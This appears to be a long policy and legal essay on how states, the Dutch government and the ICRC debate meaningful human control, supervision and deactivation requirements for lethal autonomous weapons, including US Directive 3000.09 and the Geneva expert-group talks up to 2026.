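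The wish to keep the two systems explains why the Dutch have been so careful about the scope of a ban, but not why the government rejected a general duty to preserve the possibility of intervention in 2016. Operators watch both systems and can switch them off, so, like the ship's gun in case A, both would satisfy a duty to supervise or to intervene unless a treaty required approval for each shot. The weapons protected by the 2016 rejection were those like the Harpy.

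Under the 2015 definition, the Goalkeeper and the Patriot were not autonomous weapons, since people can stop them. But the ministers named both when the Socialist Party asked for examples of autonomous weapons under sufficient human control. They also objected to the question's wording. They said no weapon has meaningful human control built into it, because control depends on how people use the weapon and in what circumstances. This view helps explain why the government preferred rules about use to a ban on particular weapons.

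### Is control beforehand enough?

In November 2015, a month after the advisers finished their report, PAX responded that outsourcing the decision to kill is in essence outsourcing morality. PAX also demanded meaningful human control, but it disagreed with the government about which weapons met that standard. The campaign PAX had helped to found wanted to ban weapons that, once activated, select and eliminate targets without such control. PAX thought human control had to continue after activation, while the government thought it could end there.

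PAX criticised the ministers in *Killer robots: het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016) ("Killer robots: the cabinet does not see the problem"). In parliament, D66 raised the main practical objection. War changes quickly, so the criteria that people program into a weapon may soon be out of date, and civilians may die as a result. The Socialist Party gave the example of a weapon that stays in the air for a long time. Someone may need to call off the mission if the situation changes during the flight. GreenLeft concluded that the government should insist on a human at least on the loop.

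The ministers replied that the commander must consider this before launch. A commander who expects that circumstances may change in ways that affect the mission should not use the weapon. One criterion is whether there are enough safeguards to minimize the risk to civilians even when the situation changes rapidly. The ministers added that, given the state of the technology, there were very few scenarios in which anyone could lawfully use such a weapon.

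This reply has some force. A conscientious commander following the Dutch approach would not launch the loitering munition of case B, because too much can change in a town in five hours. A duty to preserve the possibility of intervention would also rule out the launch. The approaches differ when the commander is careless or too optimistic. The duty would still rule out the launch, but the Dutch approach relies on the commander's assessment, and if that is wrong, nobody can correct it during the flight.

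It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a commander has followed the rule. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a working communications link much more easily than whether an officer thought hard enough before launching it. When the Socialist Party asked where the line lay between meaningful human control and its absence, the ministers answered that they could not draw an exact one because every situation is different.

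The ICRC had also said it was unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for "minimal or no human control" while the weapon operates. The ministers said they understood this reservation and agreed that using such weapons in unpredictable or fast-changing situations carried great risks, but they did not change their definition.

One of the ministers' answers is hard to reconcile with the rest. When GreenLeft asked whether they could imagine a weapon attacking several times without meaningful human control, they said they could not, and that every attack must be under such control. But if a weapon attacks six radars and nobody can contact it after launch, one decision has to provide control over all six attacks. That may be plausible if the radars are on an empty coast that an officer has studied beforehand. It becomes less plausible the longer the weapon searches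 and the more the targets differ, which was Article 36's point about individual attacks.

The advisers' argument about accountability also depends on the decision to deploy. They argued that autonomous weapons shift responsibility towards the commander who deploys the weapon and the person who activates it, rather than creating a gap. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander can be liable for a war crime after knowingly accepting a substantial risk that it would happen. Using a weapon in a situation it was not designed for, or giving it to poorly trained operators, might meet that test. The advisers conceded that, on the prevailing reading, the International Criminal Court's statute does not cover this kind of recklessness, so national courts would have to deal with it. Because nobody can punish a machine, a commander also cannot be held responsible for a weapon under the doctrine that punishes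 officers for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

### From no new rules to a ban

In 2015 the AIV and the CAVV opposed even a moratorium, a temporary halt, on autonomous weapons. Much of the technology comes from civilian industry, and inspectors would find software much harder to trace than plutonium. States had not agreed on a definition, so the advisers asked what a moratorium would cover. They knew of only five states that supported a moratorium or a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The government agreed with the advisers, and in 2016 it wanted an expert group in Geneva that would discuss autonomous weapons but not negotiate new restrictions.

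The Dutch government kept to this position for several years. In 2017 it told parliament that weapons beyond meaningful human control did not yet exist. In April 2019 the Dutch government (2019) told the expert group that international law applied in full to autonomous weapons, and that responsibility remained with commanders, their subordinates, and holders of political or administrative office. The delegation saw no reason to regard the weapons as unlawful by definition as long as they stayed under meaningful human control. In July 2021, answering a proposal from the D66 member Salima Belhaj, the government repeated that people must always be in the wider loop and promised to review its position once the advisers had updated their report.

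The update, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021), called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. The AIV and the CAVV still accepted some autonomy, and wanted the Netherlands to invest in and regulate what they now called semi-autonomous weapons. The United States, China, Russia and others were spending heavily on the technology, and the advisers considered the eleven guiding principles too broad to regulate it.

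The advisers also changed their view of when a weapon was under human control. In 2015 they described an autonomous weapon as one that selected and engaged targets "without human involvement in the narrow loop", and accepted that people could still control it through the wider loop even if they were unable to stop it. In the new report, they applied almost the same description to fully autonomous weapons, which they wanted to ban, but left out the words about the narrow loop. They also wrote that weapons which learn their own rules and attack without the possibility of human intervention are "thus without meaningful human control". At least for weapons that learn, they now treated the impossibility of intervention as a sign that control was missing.

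The advisers still thought that many people should share control. They wrote that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people need to exercise control. They included a model by the Asser Institute, a Dutch research institute for international law, that assigns tasks to each stage. Developers should design the interaction between human and machine so that it preserves control. Buyers should test and certify the weapon. During deployment, commanders and operators should monitor it continuously and be able to override it. Politicians also have a role, for example by deciding that the armed forces may use a weapon only at sea, or only in defence. The advisers wanted the government to cover such choices in its letters informing parliament about military missions.

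The Dutch concept thus included supervision and intervention. The advisers' list of issues to consider when using a weapon included the target, the area, the duration, the presence of civilians, and "the scope for human supervision, intervention or deactivation". Under their criteria for regulation, operators should be able to monitor a weapon remotely so that they can intervene, especially when it may use lethal force. Designers should ensure that it switches itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds the planned time or area. The advisers offered these as possible criteria, so it is not clear that a weapon without a communications link would always be ruled out. The ICRC opposed any use of autonomous weapons against people, but the advisers could accept attacks on combatants by weapons under meaningful human control.

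In 2015 the advisers had found no accountability gap. In their 2021 report, they acknowledged that when control is divided among many people, it is quite possible that nobody would be legally liable for a harmful outcome, because each person had properly performed their assigned task. They suggested that states might accept strict liability, particularly for technical failures, which would require a state to pay for damage even if it was not at fault. Strict liability would not apply to a lawful attack on a military target. It would help victims obtain compensation, but it would not identify anyone who had been in control.

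In their reply of June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren divided the states in the Geneva talks into four groups, ranging from those that considered existing law adequate to those that wanted to ban a large number of autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify the law but would not commit themselves to a ban. Now they accepted the recommendation to pursue one, possibly through a new protocol to the Convention, together with more specific rules for other autonomous weapons. Their conditions were that the states developing these weapons should join and that the Dutch armed forces must be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. They also warned that too broad a definition could lead to a ban on the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while too narrow a definition would produce a ban with no practical effect. The Dutch position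 in 2016 had the second problem.

Hoekstra and Ollongren said the main purpose of the ban was to preserve "human judgment" in the deployment of autonomous weapons. Seven years earlier, the advisers had rejected judgement as too limited a concept. The ministers kept control as a means to judgement, because the people who bear the legal duties in an attack have to exercise judgement and need control over the weapon to do so. They also noted that the expert group had agreed on the need to preserve human judgement but had reached no consensus on meaningful human control. Diplomacy as well as law probably contributed to the change of emphasis.

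They declined to define meaningful human control. They argued that a missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for a different degree of control than chaotic fighting in a densely populated area, and that no single definition would fit both. They considered the advisers' criteria a good basis for regulation. In its *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023), the Dutch delegation called for "a set of measures" to deal with the challenges and opportunities of autonomous weapons. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the expert group the following year, but his drafts as chair do not represent the Dutch position.

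The Dutch position leaves open whether the Harpy is acceptable. In 2015 it was the example of an autonomous weapon that people could lawfully use under meaningful human control. It might still be acceptable, because it does not learn and someone decides where and for how long it searches. But it selects and attacks its target without human involvement, and nobody can intervene, which brings it close to what the advisers wanted to ban in 2021. Hoekstra and Ollongren named two weapons that a ban must spare, but unlike the Harpy, both can be switched off by their operators.

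## Why do other states ask for supervision or the ability to intervene?

Some governments ask for supervision or intervention because circumstances change after launch, and only someone who can still send the weapon commands can respond. The Dutch ministers relied on the commander's assessment before launch and accepted weapons that nobody could stop afterwards. Poland, Belgium, Austria and others wanted people to be able to correct that assessment if it proved wrong. In support, they could cite an existing legal duty to call off attacks and note that engineers can build and test a stop function.

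### What the governments asked for

In 2018 Poland told the expert group that humanitarian law requires an appropriate level of human control and supervision over the selection and attack of targets. It said people must above all have "an ability to intervene after activation" and a way to switch the weapon off when necessary. *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions for PAX, quotes the statement (Kayser and Beck, 2018). Poland evidently thought being able to stop a weapon mattered more than watching it. Its main reasons were ethical. It held that only people can answer for a decision to use force, because they can reason about right and wrong and machines cannot.

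Slovenia wanted human intervention to be possible "in all phases" of the weapon's operation, although it thought a moratorium unrealistic and supported developing such weapons under strict conditions. Greece wanted commanders and operators to stay on the loop, mainly to protect human dignity. Austria stressed the ability to intervene, and in 2019 it said the rule of precautions requires that people be able to override the system. It argued that battlefield circumstances change, and that it may be impossible to judge proportionality correctly in populated areas where the situation changes quickly.

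Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg were the most specific. In a joint paper of March 2019, which Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, reproduce, they listed four characteristics that would raise serious legal, humanitarian or ethical concerns in a lethal weapon:

- It can go through a targeting cycle, with the aim of applying lethal force, without any human intervention.
- It can switch to lethal mode without any human intervention.
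- Nobody can interrupt or deactivate its autonomous mode.
- It can redefine its mission or objective without any human intervention.

Any one of these was enough to make a weapon problematic. The demand for a way to deactivate the weapon is the strictest, because people must still be able to reach the weapon after activation. Elsewhere in the list, "intervention" seems to cover any human act, including acts before launch. An officer who chooses the type of target and the search area has arguably intervened in the targeting cycle. The munition that hunts for radars without a radio link might therefore pass the other three tests, but it would fail the deactivation test, which a ship's gun would pass because its crew can switch it off.

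Belgium also explained that the longer a weapon operates and the further it can travel, the less anyone knows about when, where and why it will attack. A draft resolution by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, adds that human intervention may be necessary to "remedy shortcomings at the development stage and at the point of activation". This is the best argument for intervention, because limits set before launch protect civilians only against mistakes that someone foresaw, and a person who can stop the weapon may also be able to prevent unforeseen ones.

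France used "supervision" for a different purpose, to define the weapons it considered unacceptable. In 2018 it described a lethal autonomous weapon as totally autonomous, "without any form of human supervision from the moment of activation", outside any chain of command, and able to replace the rules people had given it. France said that no such weapon existed and it would have no military use. The definition is so narrow that, read literally, it would not cover a weapon whose operator glanced at a screen once an hour. But France also wanted the chain of command to have at least intermittent communication links with its weapons, and wanted people to make any changes to the mission.

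None of these governments opposed human control. Poland favoured a political declaration in support of it. Belgium called meaningful human control "essential" and presented the four characteristics as signs that it was missing. Luxembourg considered a degree of it mandatory, and Ireland spoke of "meaningful or effective" control. In 2018 Austria, with Brazil and Chile, proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. A statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, uses both "sufficient levels of human control" and "sufficient human supervision" within a few lines.

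States' vocabulary has continued to overlap. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg signed Argentina and others' *Working paper* (2022), which refers to "human control and judgement". Schelstraete's presentation on the talks, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), lists meaningful human control among the points that Belgium emphasises, and the need for a "kill-switch" among the questions that states had discussed. According to Chronicle.lu, Luxembourg's cabinet approved a definition of autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and use force against a target "without human intervention". The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) also characterises the weapons by the absence of intervention. Both definitions use "intervention" only to identify which weapons are autonomous, not to require that anyone be able to stop them.

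A government that asks for intervention may want the same thing as one that asks for meaningful human control. The disagreement is over whether control can end once the weapon is activated. Estonia thought the decision to use the weapon was perhaps the most important point at which people exercise control. Estonia and Finland argued in a joint paper that control could be meaningful even if nobody exercised it at the moment of the strike.

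### China and weapons that nobody can terminate

China has objected to unstoppable weapons since at least April 2018, when, as Lawfare reports, it listed "impossibility for termination" among the defining features of lethal autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same phrase in a proposal to ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

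- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes in the task or controls it from beginning to end.
- Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China describes an acceptable weapon as one that may be highly autonomous but is always under human control, and whose operation people can suspend at any time. This sounds at least as strict as Poland's position, but China proposed to ban only weapons with all five characteristics on its list, whereas Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg considered each characteristic on theirs a problem by itself. One of China's five is killing regardless of the target, which already violates the rule of distinction, so its ban would add little to existing law.

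The radar-hunting munition without a link falls between the two categories. It is not acceptable, because nobody can terminate its attack, but it is not unacceptable either, because it does not learn or strike at random. China's paper does not explain how to treat such weapons. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako notes that China kept the requirement of all five characteristics through the 2025 talks. He thinks this requirement leaves considerable room for weapons that people only supervise, including some that China is developing.

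At the expert group's last session, in early September 2026, China asked for a weaker rule on deactivation. The draft text listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as a measure of control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According to an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), China proposed instead that developers include "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, and explained that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation is a useful safeguard, but it is set in advance and does not let a person who sees a mistake coming stop the attack. The words "as needed" would also let each state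 decide which weapons require a stop function, although China had said in 2022 that people must be able to suspend any acceptable weapon at any time.

### The duty to call off an attack

The legal argument for intervention rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to call off an attack on a protected target or one that would harm civilians excessively. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards this duty as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

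The ICRC (2019) told the expert group that because the duty continues after the decision to attack, attackers must remain aware of changes. For autonomous weapons, it said, this requires someone to supervise both the weapon and the target area, with the means and time to intervene. The ICRC concluded that these weapons must remain under human supervision and must allow the user, "where feasible", to cancel, suspend or modify an attack until the weapon carries it out.

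Suppose an officer launches a munition to destroy an enemy radar, and twenty minutes later a convoy of refugees stops beside the radar. If the officer has a picture of the area and a link to the munition, the danger to the refugees becomes apparent and the officer must call off the attack. Without the picture and the link, the officer may never learn that the refugees are there.

But Article 57 cannot be read as requiring the power to stop every weapon at every moment, because it does not ban artillery, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. If refugees reach the target while the shell is in the air, the gunners cannot stop it, and the law does not require them to do the impossible. Finland made the same point in 2026, when it told the expert group that every weapon has a "point of no return".

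The qualification "where feasible" also complicates the ICRC's argument. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account, and the ICRC acknowledged that autonomy may make some of them unfeasible. But the rule of precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so a state cannot escape the duty to cancel attacks by buying munitions without a communications link and then claiming that cancelling is not feasible. A commander who expects the situation to change should choose a munition that someone can call back, if one is available.

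The ICRC said that using an autonomous weapon that does not let people cancel or suspend an attack would "likely be unlawful" where there is a reasonable likelihood that circumstances will change enough to make the attack unlawful. It did not say that every autonomous weapon must have a link. The shell is different because, like the catapult's stone, it lands before much can change. A loitering munition reaches its point of no return much later, and until then a person with a link could still prevent the strike.

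On this reading, Article 57 supports a duty to preserve the possibility of intervention when a weapon operates for long enough in a place where conditions can change significantly. The Dutch ministers might accept this, since they had told parliament that a commander who expects such changes should not use a weapon that nobody can stop. Both approaches depend on someone's forecast of what will change, which may be wrong.

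To address this problem, Ireland proposed in 2026 that, however people exercise control, they must keep the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Norway supported the idea, citing Article 57, which also requires constant care to spare civilians. Norway said that a judgement made before activation may be enough, but not always, because attackers must reassess an attack when circumstances change. It did not read the Irish proposal as requiring constant direct control. If the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

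Pakistan argued that a commander's care is not enough. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Under a rule that requires only care, a commander who was diligent before launch has complied, "whatever the system was capable of doing". The Dutch position of 2016 has the same weakness.

Finland thought the Irish wording went too far, because one could read it as requiring an operator to be able to intervene at any point. It suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system". It added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort the attack at any point of the authorised operation, even when people can no longer do so directly. This may save lives, for instance if a munition breaks off its attack when its camera detects a person near the radar. But the munition can respond only to dangers that its designers anticipated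 and its sensors can detect, so it is a poor substitute for a human who notices something unexpected.

### What an inspector can test

Demanding a stop function also has a practical advantage over demanding "meaningful" control, because people can test whether a stop function works. Before buying a loitering munition, a defence ministry can order it to abort at various distances and stages of its search, and record how often it aborts and how long it takes. The ministry can also cut the link to see what the munition does, and check whether operators can see on the screen who is near the target. But reviewers who agree on every fact about a weapon may still disagree about whether human control over it is meaningful.

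A stop function is also easier to test than the weapon's ability to choose its targets correctly. The ICRC observed that nobody can test an autonomous weapon against everything it might encounter. A munition that recognizes targets correctly in a desert trial may fail to do so in a village. The abort command doesn't change with the surroundings, although buildings and hills may block the signal.

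Engineers already write and apply such requirements for civilian systems. After a meeting with independent specialists in 2018, the ICRC reported that industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. The standards also cover predictability, reliability and operational limits. However, a factory robot does not face an enemy trying to disable its stop button, as a weapon might.

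In 2018 Belgium distinguished control by design, which comes from technical features such as the interface, from control in use, which comes from the procedures people follow. An expert called Dickow drew the same distinction in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*. Dickow thought the operator must first understand the situation and then always have the option to intervene. Inspectors can test the technical features quite well, but they can learn less about whether a tired operator in the middle of a battle will understand what is happening. There are experiments with human supervisors on this question.

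Calls for supervision or intervention also tend to use vague words. The ICRC wrote that a weapon must allow for "meaningful, timely, human intervention", and that even this is not a complete solution, partly because of automation bias. Somebody must still decide how many seconds make an intervention timely and how much an operator must see for it to be meaningful. Poland asked for an "appropriate" level of supervision, which is no easier to measure. A treaty could set numbers, such as a maximum delay between the order and the abort, but a delay that is acceptable for a slow drone could be too long for a missile.

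Other states may not be able to see the test results either. Governments carry out their own weapons reviews, and Austria complained in 2019 that these lacked common criteria and transparency. Mako says that China reveals very little about its reviews, and that other major powers also say little about the autonomous weapons they are building. A duty to include a stop function would be easier to verify than a duty to exercise meaningful control, but only if states let someone inspect the weapons.

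### Jamming, lost links and fast attacks

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam communication links. Schelstraete lists countering electronic warfare and the need for "superhuman machine speed" among the arguments for them. Bulgaria, which considered human intervention in decisions to use force necessary, acknowledged in 2018 that such intervention requires excellent communication links.

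Designers have to decide what a weapon should do when it loses its link. If it breaks off the attack, civilians are safer, but an enemy with a good jammer can defeat it. If it continues, it remains useful, but nobody can correct a mistake. A compromise is to let it continue briefly within narrow limits, then make it land or destroy itself. An intermittent link of the kind France accepted would also help. For example, the munition might have to make contact every ten minutes to keep searching. People could not stop an attack between contacts, but they could correct a mistaken pre-launch judgement at the next contact.

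The 2019 paper by Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg does not settle whether a weapon that has a stop function but loses its link counts as one that can be deactivated. If a treaty required the link to work throughout the attack, armed forces could not use many of these weapons against a capable enemy. If it required only that the weapon have a receiver, a commander could comply even when launching it into an area where jamming was certain. A sensible rule would probably require commanders to consider foreseeable jamming before launch.

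In 2026 Singapore told the expert group that incoming threats may reach an air defence system within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. It thought the Irish proposal implied constant human control, which it considered impossible in such a case and contrary to the idea of autonomy. Israel also objected to wording that might suggest continuous supervision. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operating parameters, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it.

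As with the ship's gun, this is a good objection to a veto over each shot, but a weaker one to a requirement that people be able to switch the system off. A crew with no time to assess an incoming missile usually has time to switch off the gun if it learns that an airliner is approaching.

Estonia raised a more basic objection in 2018. It said that operators can sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of their ability to adjust it, and mentioned precision-guided munitions. A bomb that steers itself to a chosen building may put fewer civilians at risk than one that depends on continuous manual corrections. The operator has less influence over the bomb's flight but more over what it hits, which matters more if the purpose of control is to limit harm to civilians.

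### The Red Cross: one requirement among several

The ICRC has adopted much of this reasoning and treats supervision as only part of human control. In March 2019 it named three key elements: supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate, predictability and reliability, and operational constraints such as limits on area and duration. It said that constant supervision may be required. That August, it called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements".

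The elements have to work together. An operator can supervise a weapon properly only if its search area is small enough to watch. Limits on area and time make the outcome easier to predict, but the ICRC expected these limits alone to ensure lawful attacks only in the narrowest of circumstances, because most battlefields are too unpredictable. A stop function would not be enough for a weapon that learns or sets its own goals after deployment. The ICRC considers such a weapon beyond human control and unlawful, because the user's assessment at activation becomes invalid as soon as the weapon changes its behaviour.

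By 2026 the ICRC put less weight on direct control of the machine. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the machine directly. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This sounds more flexible than the ICRC's 2019 position, and it fits Estonia's guided bomb example.

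Israel and others regarded the measures in the draft text, including the ability to deactivate a weapon, as tools that armed forces might use where appropriate. The ICRC replied that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. It pointed out that the draft says only that a user "can" do some of these things, so a commander must be able to deactivate the weapon but need not do so. The ICRC also wanted to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed may no longer be a lawful target by the time the weapon finds it.

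The ICRC still uses the older phrase for the whole set of requirements. In its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council, and the ICRC (2026) published her speech under a title that refers simply to "human control".

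## Why do some states reject "control" as a legal standard?

The United States argues that the law of war sets out what people may attack and how careful they must be, but does not require any particular degree of control over a weapon. Russia and Israel also oppose the expert group's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain and Australia accept the phrase, and Estonia has long spoken of human control, but all three agree with the United States that existing law contains no separate duty of control.

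### Lawful attacks without close control

At its simplest, the American argument is that the law requires attacks to have lawful effects, and that the degree of control over a weapon is a poor guide to whether they will. For example, a soldier has almost complete control over where a rifle points and can still murder a prisoner with it. A crew may obey every rule of war when firing a missile that nobody can recall.

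Less control can mean greater accuracy. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew can no longer guide them. The crew therefore plans the shot so that the chosen enemy tanks will probably be the only targets in view when the sensor switches on. A tired gunner under fire who steers a missile by hand has more control over its flight but may well hit something else. A rule that required close control would favour the hand-steered missile, which might lead to more civilian deaths.

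American policy uses a similar standard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. These include civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The standard is whether the result matches the intention, regardless of how closely anyone steered the weapon.

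This argument works best when a person has picked the target. Suppose instead that an officer sends an autonomous weapon to destroy any tank in a valley, and it hits one whose crew is waving a white flag. The weapon followed its instructions, but the officer would have spared that tank if asked. Greater precision would not have prevented this. The directive similarly classes the homing missile as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a particular formation of tanks, whereas "a particular model of tank" is too general to count as a selected target.

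### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Since 2012 the directive has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or specify when anyone must exercise this judgment. This requirement applies to the weapon's design, while those who order its use or operate it must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

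The more specific requirements are easier to apply. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon, and the armed services must certify that its operators have been trained.

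Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the types of target or the intended surroundings requires a new review.

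The ship's gun in case A would not need this approval. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects and an operator can stop them. It also exempts similar defences for uncrewed vehicles. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover mines.

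The directive does not prohibit the munition in case B, which searches a town for five hours without a radio link, but would normally require senior approval for it. Because the munition cannot receive input from an operator, it would have to break off by itself when it reached its limits. It is unclear whether someone must be able to use the "procedures" for deactivation after launch. The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive incorporates, are stricter and call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. If the munition used AI, its designers would have to meet that requirement, perhaps with automatic self-destruction.

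The directive's 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve such weapons. On its release, a department official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 was therefore wrong to suggest that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop".

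Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Much of the directive is still more concrete than what states have proposed in Geneva, and an engineer could build a weapon to meet many of its requirements. Its main weakness is that the Pentagon decides for itself what level of judgement is appropriate. Outsiders can hardly check those decisions, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about its reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

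### Has the directive changed?

The Department of Defense amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, which kept the phrase about human judgement. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense called the replacement "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch largely agreed. There was no new version in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

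On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July, and the department had apparently not released it by early December.

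The outcome of the revision is hard to predict. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in July a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If Congress passed it, the department could no longer drop the phrase by itself.

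The memorandum also requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to what Poland and Belgium mean by supervision and intervention. The United States evidently wants people to control its weapons, but it objects to other states turning that aim into a legal standard.

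### The exchange of May 2025

The United States set out this objection on 28 May 2025, when the expert group met online. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had asked whether humanitarian law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can exercise control beforehand. Varella (2025) describes the discussion in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, written for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks.

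The United States replied that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, since no treaty contained such a rule and none had developed in customary law. It also said that states read this term, and others like "meaningful human control", in different ways, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave even more room for disagreement. It wanted the group to spell out the existing core rules and the specific measures that help people follow them, of which control of a weapon was only one.

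Other delegations' remarks that day suggest the Americans were right that people interpret "control" differently. South Africa took control to mean operating the weapon directly, with human oversight throughout targeting, and judgement to mean the higher-level decision to authorise its use. Australia counted design, testing and setting parameters as control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target, and thought control included an element of judgement. Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of the attack. If the three states signed a treaty requiring "control", South Africa might consider unlawful a weapon that Australia and Germany considered properly controlled.

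But the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise. It could mean a decision on each target or one decision before a long search. This ambiguity matters less in the Pentagon, where three officials can decide what the phrase requires of a given weapon, than in Geneva, where the states have no such body. South Korea, which shared the American concern about confusion, suggested adding a footnote or a one-page explanation if the group kept the compromise phrase. Austria proposed an annex with examples of good practice.

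### Who objects to the word, and who to a new duty?

Russia was the other delegation that called the term subjective. It also said that the term had no general relation to international law. Yet it accepted that people can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of use, by testing it, and by intervening or deactivating it in time. This list closely resembles the ICRC's, but Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, so that no state could accuse another of choosing too little. Russia thus objects both to the term and to a binding international standard, which fits its refusal to "negotiate" an instrument in November 2026.

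Israel opposed the term too, though Varella does not say why. In its 2026 statements, Israel treated the draft's measures as optional tools, which suggests that it also objects to new duties.

The United Kingdom supported the term. It agreed with the United States that humanitarian law does not itself require human control, but said control was essential for complying with the law. In the UK's view, people must be able to make informed judgements about using a weapon and to control its effects, and both depend on the context. It used "judgement" to mean deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, and "control" to mean ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life and limiting its effects in use. Its support for the term rests on existing duties and does not commit it to a new one. Australia took much the same view and accepted the phrase as a compromise.

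India's position on "control" is harder to determine. Varella records no Indian contribution to the exchange over the term. In 2019 India favoured a narrow definition of autonomous weapons that would exempt many existing weapons from any new duty, whether states called it control or judgement, but this is not an objection to either word.

Estonia had made the argument about means and ends six years earlier. In *Statement by Estonia* (2019), its Permanent Mission told the expert group that the need for human control "does not arise from any discrete rule of international law". In its view, control is a practical way to ensure that the use of force is lawful, and how much is needed for that purpose depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Estonia's example of precision-guided munitions, from the year before, shows why requiring a fixed amount would make little sense, since less control over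 a bomb's flight can mean more control over what it hits.

The Estonians were also puzzled by the complaint that autonomous weapons cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They said that only states and people have legal duties, so the question is whether an operator can use the weapon lawfully. They cited Australia's "system of control" and, like Australia, thought that many human decisions, from design to use, could together provide the necessary control even if no single one did.

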